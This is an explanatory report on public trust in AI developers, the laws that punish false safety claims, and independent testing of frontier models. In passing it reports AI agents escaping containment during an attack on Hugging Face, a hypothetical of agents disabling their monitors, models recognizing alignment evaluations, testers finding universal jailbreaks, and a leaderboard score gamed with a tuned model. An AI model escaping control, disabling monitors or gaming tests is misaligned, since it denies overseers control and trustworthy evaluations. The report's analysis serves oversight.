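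These figures suggest that few Americans consider the companies candid, but the 87% who didn't call them upfront don't necessarily consider them dishonest. At least 54% agreed with neither the statement about being upfront nor the one about downplaying concerns. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have thought companies differ too much for either statement to fit.

None of these pollsters asked whether people believed a specific assurance, such as OpenAI's claim that it monitors its agents, and none listed fraud or deception by AI companies as a possible reason for distrust. In Morning Consult's list, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, and 33% agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data. Both statements concern conduct, but the results don't show why respondents agreed with them.

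The polls also suggest that distrust of AI leaders does not make people dismiss warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have both had this worry and distrusted the leaders, some of whom issue the same warning. These respondents may have heard the warning from independent scientists, or found it more believable coming from people with a product to sell. A poll cannot detect this pattern if it asks about "trust" without separating assurances from warnings.

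Estimates of public fear also depend heavily on wording. Only 20% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies' products posed a real risk of ending human civilization. The two results are compatible because being somewhat concerned about a possibility requires much less conviction than picking it from a list of accusations.

A pollster could measure the effect of misconduct by showing all respondents the same safety claim from an AI company and asking how likely it is to be true. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read about a settled fraud case against the company. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the case affected belief in the claim, at least among people who had just read about it.

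### Other explanations for distrust

People may also distrust AI companies because they fear for their jobs, even if the companies have been honest about that threat. In Quinnipiac University's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

People also fear what others will do with AI. In a September poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. These fears do not imply that anyone has lied, because a company can make a dangerous tool and describe it accurately.

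Some distrust of AI companies is part of a wider distrust of large institutions and does not depend on what the companies do. Morning Consult asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly, and again subtracted distrust from trust. AI companies scored −14, slightly better than large technology companies at −18 and much better than the federal government at −28. Only friends, family members and the respondents themselves had positive scores.

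The young adults in the CNBC poll distrusted three executives with very different records about equally. Wilkins reports that 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg to act responsibly on AI, compared with 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. If specific accusations were the main cause of distrust, the gaps would probably be wider. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him.

Party politics affects trust in AI companies more than the steady national figures suggest. Pew found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, but Gottfried and colleagues show that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Misconduct alone explains this split poorly, because the companies' conduct was the same for both parties. President Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain some of it, although Democrats and Republicans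 may also have followed different news.

Trust in ChatGPT also varies widely between countries. Morning Consult measured net trust in 28 countries and found 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India, 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. OpenAI's record is much the same everywhere, but countries differ in how much people hear about it, what they use ChatGPT for and what they expect from companies generally. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States and rose by 9.9 in India.

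### Trust before and after scandals

Pew's longest series does not show the fall in trust after major scandals that would be expected if misconduct were driving distrust. According to Park, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. Most of the prominent accusations against frontier developers date from that stable period, including the piracy suit against Anthropic and the dispute over Meta's leaderboard score. The survey question is about AI rather than the companies, so a loss of trust in the companies might not appear in the results.

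Morning Consult's brand tracking found that net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026. During that year, a judge ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and it dropped its promise to pause. Net trust in Google's Gemini rose by 6 points, although politicians had accused Google of breaking its safety promises. Net trust fell by 5 points for Meta AI and by 5.5 for xAI, which had missed its own deadline for a safety framework.

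The fall for xAI fits the idea that broken promises reduce trust, but the rise for Anthropic does not. Neither result is strong evidence, because about 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in early 2026 and 80% had no opinion of xAI. Many respondents had probably never heard of the conduct in question, so it could not have reduced their trust.

Laughlin notes that average trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and began to fall amid bad news about layoffs, deepfakes, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Laughlin does not list fraud among these stories, and the timing does not show that any of them caused the fall.

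The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came between two Quinnipiac polls, which gives a rare chance to compare opinion before and after an incident. The table shows the two questions with results from both polls.

| Opinion | March 19–23, 2026 | September 24–27, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% | 53% | −2 points |
| Would oppose a data center in their community | 65% | 72% | +7 points |

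Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Combined with the other poll's margin of 3.5 points, this gives a margin of √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points, for changes between the two polls. The small fall in the share expecting harm could be chance. The rise in opposition to data centers is large enough that it is probably real, but the most common reason opponents gave in March was electricity costs, which have little to do with an escaped AI agent.

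The larger change came before the attack, when the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March 2026.

This does not prove that the attack had no effect. Quinnipiac's March release reports no question about trust in AI leaders, so nobody can tell from the two polls whether that trust fell. A person could also trust OpenAI less after July without expecting more harm in their own life, and people who already had no trust could not report less.

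The two polls also do not test a reaction to deception. In September the public knew that OpenAI's containment had failed, but the cause could have been incompetence. California did not file its suit accusing the company of misleading people about its safeguards until November. If YouGov repeats the question it asked three days before that suit, the answers will give a somewhat better comparison, although much else happened that month.

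### An experiment on AI washing

Experiments can separate the effect of deception from everything else in the news, because the researchers decide at random who learns of it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-Washing*, ran one with 401 people. Participants read about a company that either did or did not use AI, and that either said it used AI or said it did not. This produced four groups:

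| | Company says it uses AI | Company says it does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Company uses AI** | Honest claim | False denial |
| **Company does not use AI** | False boast | Honest denial |

People judged the company more harshly for a false denial than for an honest one, but a false boast had no such effect. The harsher judgments appeared to come from a feeling of betrayal, which also lowered people's opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it.

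This result would surprise anyone who expects AI washing to destroy public trust. People may be so used to boasting in advertisements that they barely hold it against a company. They may also object more to companies using AI secretly because they want to know when a machine is making decisions about them.

The experiment had about 100 people in each group and could have missed a small effect, so it does not show that boasting is harmless. The participants were also consumers with no stake in the company they were judging. Someone who had invested their savings in Nate would probably be more upset by a false boast.

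The result applies to safety claims only by analogy. A false assurance that agents are under control conceals something people would want to know, so it resembles the false denial more than the boast. If the analogy holds, undisclosed containment failures would reduce trust in OpenAI more than an exaggerated claim about a model's abilities would. But participants in the experiment learned for certain that the company's statement was false, whereas the public usually hears an accusation and a denial.

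### Dishonesty, incompetence and apologies

The public's reaction may also depend on whether a failure looks like an integrity violation or a competence violation. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) showed participants a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some participants were told that the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and others that the applicant was accused of deliberately breaking them. The applicant either apologized or denied responsibility.

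An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial restored more when the accusation was of dishonesty. This is probably because people know that skilled people sometimes make mistakes, so an apology and a promise to learn can reassure them. But they think honest people seldom cheat, so they see an admission of cheating as a sign of the person's character, and a promise to improve does little to offset it.

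The same incident could therefore affect trust in an AI company very differently depending on how the public understands it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents. A frank apology might recover much of the lost trust if staff missed the signs, but if they ignored them, the experiment suggests that admitting it would harm the company more than denying it.

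A dishonest company may therefore keep more trust by lying again, but this is risky. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, applicants who had apologized kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation when evidence of guilt emerged afterwards. Denial worked better when the evidence showed innocence. So denial helps a guilty company only while the truth stays hidden, as much of what happens inside AI companies does.

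Compensation may repair trust better than words do. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) studied people playing a repeated game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each can gain more by exploiting the other. After a breach, apologies and simple explanations restored some cooperation, and offering something of value restored more. Unlike in the accounting experiment, admitting the breach generally worked better than denying it. The players had seen the breach themselves, which may have made a denial harder to believe.

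To settle a lawsuit, Anthropic paid authors whose books it had copied. That payment resembles compensation of this kind, but a regulator deciding whether to believe Anthropic's test results received nothing, and there is no obvious way to compensate the public for a misleading system card.

Both experiments measured reactions to one person or one opponent over a short period. An AI company is a large organization that the public knows mostly through the news, and lawyers review its apologies. The public probably distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in much the same way as participants did, but there is no reason to expect the effects to be the same size.

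### When one company's misconduct hurts others

The Volkswagen scandal provides the best evidence that one company's deception can hurt its competitors. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the carmaker had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, so the fraud was proven.

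In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues compared US sales of German carmakers other than Volkswagen with those of non-German carmakers, before and after the Volkswagen scandal broke. They estimated that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles. Some buyers may have switched to these makers from Volkswagen, so the damage to German carmakers' shared reputation had to outweigh any such gain. They concluded that avoidance of diesel cars contributed to the drop but was not the main cause.

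Volkswagen's software is fairly similar to Meta's specially tuned leaderboard model. The study also measured purchases, which are better evidence than poll answers. If an AI company were convicted of rigging its safety tests, its competitors would have good reason to worry about their own sales, even if they had done nothing wrong.

But the spillover among carmakers depended on buyers seeing "German cars" as a group. It is unclear whether people would associate a scandal at OpenAI with all AI companies, the American ones, or only those that talk a lot about safety. An American who no longer wanted a German car could also buy a Toyota, but someone who has lost faith in all frontier developers has no alternative except to give up the technology.

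Sales are also an imperfect measure of belief. Some people may have avoided BMWs because they expected the resale value to fall, while still believing what BMW said about its emissions. The study shows that a proven deception can hurt a whole group of companies commercially. People probably believed those companies less as well, but this isn't certain.

A different kind of spillover starts with an AI system's behavior. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on whether learning of one assistant's immoral act makes people think worse of others. In the first, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant. When the assistant acted immorally, they thought worse of it and of its whole group, either chatbots or human assistants. The effect was about as large for humans as for chatbots.

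The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. An AI's bad act still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but a human's no longer lowered opinions of humans in general. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, as they often do with groups they don't belong to.

If this holds outside the laboratory, the attack on Hugging Face may have made people more suspicious of Claude and Gemini, although only OpenAI's agents took part. It is less clear whether the finding applies to executives who lie. The second experiment might suggest that people would judge Altman individually, because he is a named human. But in the first, people generalized from a human in a role, and "AI executive" is a role. Neither experiment measured whether people believed the AI company's safety claims.

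### What people do despite their distrust

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024. The question changed slightly between the two surveys, but not enough to explain the increase. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the companies stayed at 59%.

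People often use AI without trusting its answers. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of respondents said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answers can still ask it for recipe ideas and check the cooking time elsewhere.

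Using a product is even weaker evidence that someone believes its safety claims, because most of the risk those claims concern falls on other people. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a student who stopped using it for homework would lose the benefit and be no safer. Many people also use whatever their employer provides.

Refusing to use AI is also not good evidence that someone disbelieves companies' safety claims. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew asked people who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons. The most common major reasons were lack of interest (60%), concern about personal information (54%) and doubt about accuracy (45%). None of the five was about whether companies tell the truth about dangerous models, so the survey did not measure how many people avoid chatbots for that reason.

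Investors also seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares began trading in a record sale on November 19, 2026, one day after the coalition published its statement that Anthropic is not a safe company. The sale is weak evidence that investors examined the accusation and rejected it. Buyers in a public offering usually place their orders before trading begins, so many had probably decided before they saw the statement. Its main charges were also already known, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier.

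An investor who fully believed the statement might still have bought the shares. A company that races ahead may be more profitable than a cautious one, at least for a few years. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. An investor might also distrust Anthropic's safety claims but expect customers to believe them, which would be enough to sustain its revenue.

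A better test would look at how the share price moves when investors learn something new about the company's honesty, such as a court finding that it falsified a safety report. Even then, a fall could reflect expected fines and lost contracts as well as doubt about the company's safety claims. Anthropic's shares have been trading for less than three weeks, so there has been little opportunity to run this test.

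## Laws that punish false statements about safety

Investors who don't believe everything Anthropic says about safety still have some protection if they buy its shares, because they can sue over false statements in the documents a company uses to sell its shares. Customers and state governments can sue on other grounds. These laws make a false safety claim expensive after the company publishes it, but they don't require anyone to check the claim first. The cost depends on which law applies.

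| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | A claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material | An order to stop and, in some cases, payments |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | State and local prosecutors; anyone who lost money or property through the practice | A business practice is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An order to stop and repayment; up to $2,500 per violation if prosecutors sue |
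| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A large developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or broke its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | A large developer failed to publish or report what the act requires, or made a false statement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
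| Securities Act of 1933, Section 11 | People who bought shares in the offering | The offering documents contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact | Compensation for the shares' loss of value |
| Securities fraud rule (Rule 10b-5) | Investors and the SEC | The company made a material false statement knowingly or recklessly | Damages, or fines if the SEC sues |

### The FTC's demand for evidence

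The FTC reads a company's claim as a reasonable customer would, and it does not have to show that the claim deceived anyone. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as hospitals, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

The agency also expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. The amount required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of better evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. A developer breaks this rule if it announces that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon before testing it, even if later tests support the claim.

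Consumer protection law suits some safety claims badly because it protects people as customers. A student who picks a chatbot for homework may not care whether the developer monitors tests of unreleased models. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims, and claims about safety, matter to customers, but a company could try to show that its claim about monitoring didn't affect anyone's choice. The people most at risk from a catastrophe may also never have bought anything from the company.

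Only the FTC can sue under this law. The agency often cannot make a first offender pay, as Evolv's settlement showed, but a company that later violates an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC has begun to examine frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post with no named author, links to an Axios report that the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and is not an accusation.

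### California's Unfair Competition Law and the nonprofits' suit

A "fraudulent" practice is easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law than fraud is under most other laws, because it only has to be likely to deceive the public. The law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other statutes. A company that breaks one of those statutes in the course of business has usually broken this law too.

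The maximum penalty of $2,500 applies to each violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company owed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a similar one on false advertising. A developer with millions of Californian users could face a large total penalty for a single misleading assurance, depending on how a court counted the violations.

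Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages or those penalties. They can ask a judge to stop the practice and make the company return what it took from them. First they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which an advocacy group can sometimes do by pointing to what it spent in response.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit under this law in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. No court has ruled on their allegations.

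The suit is about danger far more than deception. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits say it is unlawful to develop AI that improves itself or that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outsiders' computers or can escape their developers' control. They also allege a public nuisance. None of these claims requires proof that anyone made a false statement.

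The nonprofits rely on the companies' honesty. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they list warnings by Altman, Amodei, Musk and others, write that the companies "have been frank", and conclude that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. This allegation could support a charge of deception against a company that had promised reliable control, but the nonprofits use it to argue that the work must stop.

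California sued OpenAI four days later, alleging that the company's assurances were false. The state and the nonprofits could both be right, since a company can warn truthfully about AI in general while overstating how well it contains its own models. However, a victory for the nonprofits would not show that any of the five companies had lied.

### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies whether or not anyone buys anything. In AGORA's copy of the act, the main provision bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The main provision is not limited to official documents, so it can apply to an interview or a blog post as well as a system card. It also covers warnings, so a company that invented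 a danger to impress investors could violate it.

The act makes an exception for a statement that the company made in good faith, but only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a head of safety tells a journalist that no model has ever escaped, and this turns out to be false. If she had checked a carefully kept incident log that missed one escape, the exception probably protects the company. If she sincerely believed the claim but had never looked at the log, the statement was in good faith but probably not reasonable. If the log showed no escapes but a colleague had told her that morning about one, she did not act in good faith.

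SB 53 therefore punishes some carelessness as well as lying. It doesn't specify which side must prove good faith. It also doesn't define "materially", so courts will have to decide whose decisions a statement must be able to affect.

The duty to follow one's own framework has no good-faith exception. If a developer's framework promises to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer forgets to test one, it has failed to comply even if the mistake was honest. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

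A developer can limit this duty by putting its firmest promises in a different document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which once contained the promise to pause, is separate, and the company calls it a "voluntary framework". OpenAI also has two separate frameworks.

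An attorney general could argue that the voluntary documents also fit SB 53's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If that argument failed, breaking a voluntary promise would not in itself violate the act. But lying about the promise still would, because the act's ban on false statements applies wherever the company makes them.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and only from large developers. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the act sets no fine for them if they violate it. Private plaintiffs may try to fill such gaps by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that a violation of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, but courts will have to decide whether it allows these suits.

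### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain that it imposes much the same duties as SB 53, including publishing a framework, issuing a report with each new model and sending the state confidential risk summaries. The act explicitly forbids materially false or misleading statements in what companies send to the state.

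The penalties differ mainly after a first violation, when New York's maximum rises to $3 million while California's stays at $1 million. The New York legislature originally passed much higher limits of $10 million and $30 million.

### Safety statements in a prospectus

A company offering shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, which includes a prospectus describing the company to potential buyers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue to recover their losses if the statement contained a material falsehood. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to show that anyone lied, and they usually need not have read the statement. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated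 carefully, but the company cannot.

A false statement is harder to sue over in a blog post than in a prospectus, because an investor suing over a blog post generally has to prove fraud. A company that moves a safety assurance from a blog into a prospectus can therefore become liable for an honest mistake.

The SEC does not vouch for what companies file. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But investors can sue over false statements in the document, which gives the company's lawyers and bankers a reason to check it before the company publishes it.

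Three rules protect much of what a company might write about safety. One exempts puffery, which probably includes Anthropic's remark on the same cover that its legal structure is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. That structure, a public benefit corporation, requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) said the arrangement leaves the company wide leeway to judge whether it is benefiting society. An investor would struggle to prove that such a company had failed to do so.

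Opinions also get some protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company that writes "We believe our safeguards are adequate" can still be liable if it does not believe this, or if it leaves out facts about how it reached that view, such as that it never tested the safeguards.

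A company can protect itself from liability for a mistaken forecast by warning specifically about what could go wrong. Congress strengthened this protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's first prospectus has to rely on an older rule that judges developed. Neither version covers false statements about the present. Federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue companies that described a risk as something that might happen when it already had.

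Companies respond to these laws by warning about nearly everything. Anthropic's filing contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings are weaker evidence of candor than they seem, because they also help protect the company from lawsuits by investors.

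Prospectuses also contain less about safety than their length suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do. That matches the policy Anthropic adopted in February, and anyone who bought shares expecting a unilateral pause would struggle to claim that the prospectus misled them.

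The filing became more specific on one point as the sale approached. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2 Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Fear of liability may have encouraged this precision, since the company was finishing a document in which it would be liable for false statements even if they were unintentional. But the policy itself might have led Anthropic to make the same disclosure.

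### Comparing safety reports with what investors heard

The state laws also create records that investors can use. Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies that courts may compare a safety report with what executives told the market. Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging, although federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. The full account came out only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record. Pao and colleagues explain that the judge found the two different enough for investors to allege both that the statements were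 false and that Cruise knew this or was reckless. The ruling let the main claims proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it tells California in a confidential summary that agents disabled their monitors four times in three months, while its chief executive tells investors that its oversight of agents has been reliable. The summary would make it hard for the company to claim that nobody there knew about the problem. Connecticut has gone further by requiring large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic AI risk. Those summaries would help show what the officers and directors knew.

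However, investors may never see the summaries. California exempts them from its public records law, and federal law usually stops investors from demanding a company's internal documents until a judge decides their complaint is strong enough to continue. Investors need evidence of deception to reach that point, and the best evidence may be in those documents. The Cruise investors had the facts early because the state had acted publicly.

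### A vague claim and a specific one

A developer that says "safety is our priority" takes little legal risk. The FTC would probably call the sentence puffery, as would a judge in an investor suit or a suit under the Unfair Competition Law. The sentence might count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk under SB 53, but an attorney general would struggle to prove it false, because nearly any company can point to something it did for safety. The claim becomes riskier only if documents show that the company made no real effort.

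"Every test is monitored" is much easier to disprove. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and its monitoring failed during 30 of them, the statement is false, even though the other 99.7% were monitored. Whether the error was material depends on what happened in those 30 tests. Few people would care if they were routine spelling checks, but almost any regulator or investor would care if agents broke out during one of them.

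The specific claim would then create a different problem under each law:

- The FTC would want the evidence that the company had when it made the claim. A company that had never checked its monitoring would have broken the rule even before anyone found the 30 failures.
- California's attorney general could sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the company knew about the failures. A private plaintiff would also have to show a loss of money or property.
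- Under SB 53, the claim would have to concern catastrophic risk, and the company could avoid liability if it had sincerely and reasonably relied on a system that reported full coverage. If it had put the promise in its framework, though, the 30 failures could breach the framework despite its good faith.
- New York's ban would apply if the company repeated the claim in a report to the state.
- Investors could sue under Section 11 if the claim was in the prospectus, even if nobody knew it was false. If an executive made it on a podcast, they would have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

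The company might still argue about what "monitored" means, since it could mean software that records a test or a person who watches it. In the Cruise case, the judge let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defined that term, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Monitoring an AI agent has no equally settled standard.

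### Small fines, loose frameworks and silence

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which RAISE's main duties begin, and the largest developers earn far more. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months of sales by misdescribing a dangerous model, unless the state could count many separate violations.

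Investors can sue for much larger sums. If a company sold $10 billion of shares that lost a tenth of their value because a safety claim in the prospectus proved false, buyers could seek up to $1 billion, a thousand times the cap in SB 53. But investors are compensated for a fall in the share price, not for danger to the public, so they could recover little if the price didn't fall when a safety claim proved false. A state finding that a company had lied would help investors prove their case, so even a small fine might lead to large damages.

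A more serious weakness of the state laws is that they allow vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds and its use of outside evaluators, but mostly leaves the content to the developer. OpenAI promises a "holistic judgment", which it can almost never be said to have broken, whereas a company could clearly break a promise to stop at a stated test score. The duty to follow one's framework is therefore hardest on the developers that write the clearest ones. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this kind of loose wording.

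Liability may also lead companies to say less. Pao and colleagues advise them to check statements to investors for words like "all" and "every", and to prefer plain language that is harder to measure against a legal definition. This is sensible advice for a client, but if companies apply it to every press release, the public will learn less about how developers test their models. Warning about danger can also create legal risk. When the nonprofits filed their complaint on November 12, they quoted a passage about the scale of a possible catastrophe from the filing that Anthropic had amended two days earlier. According to the website The State of AI, a company that described the danger in its own staff's terms would hand "every plaintiff's lawyer" a damaging document.

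A company can still be liable for what it leaves out. Section 11 covers material omissions from a registration statement, and under the fraud rule a company must not omit facts if doing so makes its statements misleading. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot use the fraud rule to sue over pure silence. Outside its formal filings, a company can often avoid this kind of liability by not raising the subject.

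Mandatory publication, such as SB 53's requirement for frameworks and risk summaries, is the best answer to this problem. When a company has to publish, a penalty for false statements gives it a reason to be accurate, and the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements limits the risk to honest companies. This only works if such laws survive in court. xAI challenged a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

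Duties to publish also do not cover everything worth knowing. A chief executive who stops answering journalists' questions about escaped agents usually breaks no law, but the public loses answers it could have compared with the company's reports.

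## Independent testing and audits of claimed safety practices

A company that misdescribes its internal safety work risks a penalty only if somebody finds out. For claims about unreleased models, this usually requires an outsider with access to the company's internal work. Several AI companies gave outsiders such access in 2026, although mostly on terms that the companies influenced.

### Testing, auditing and inspecting

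A model test, an audit and a regulator's inspection can all count as independent checks, but they answer different questions.

| Check | What the checker does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Gives a model tasks or tries to get around its safeguards | That a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard can fail | Abilities the tester failed to bring out; how the company treats its models internally |
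| Audit | Compares a company's records and conduct with its framework or public claims | Whether the company did what it said | Whether that was enough to make the model safe; anything the company hid |
| Regulator's inspection | Uses legal powers to demand documents, access or answers | Whether the company broke the law | Dangers the law does not cover or the inspectors cannot recognize |

OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. A tester who questions the finished model learns nothing about the sandboxes, but an auditor could read their settings, study the logs and try to break out. A regulator could also demand records of past escapes, which a company might not show to an auditor it had invited.

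Auditors need a claim definite enough to check. An auditor checking whether OpenAI broke its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would first have had to decide what the rule meant. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra writes that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control.

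### What model tests show

Tests are better at showing that an AI system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. The AI Security Institute, which the British government established in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to the UK government, it tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards.

The institute's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried. They also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. Finding one took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. A single jailbreak refutes a claim that nobody can defeat a safeguard, but finding none would have shown only that the testers' methods failed in the time they had. Models also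 often recognize tests, which limits what any test shows. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

British taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not rely on developers' fees, and it publishes research under its own name. But it can get access to a model before release only if the developer cooperates, and it cannot fine a company whose safeguards fail.

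Outside testers may have to rely heavily on information from the developer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its written reasoning, for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. But it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary that appeared in Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This kind of review could reveal that a company drew the wrong conclusion from its data, but probably not that it supplied false scores.

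### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also examined the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, which set out why the company thinks its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

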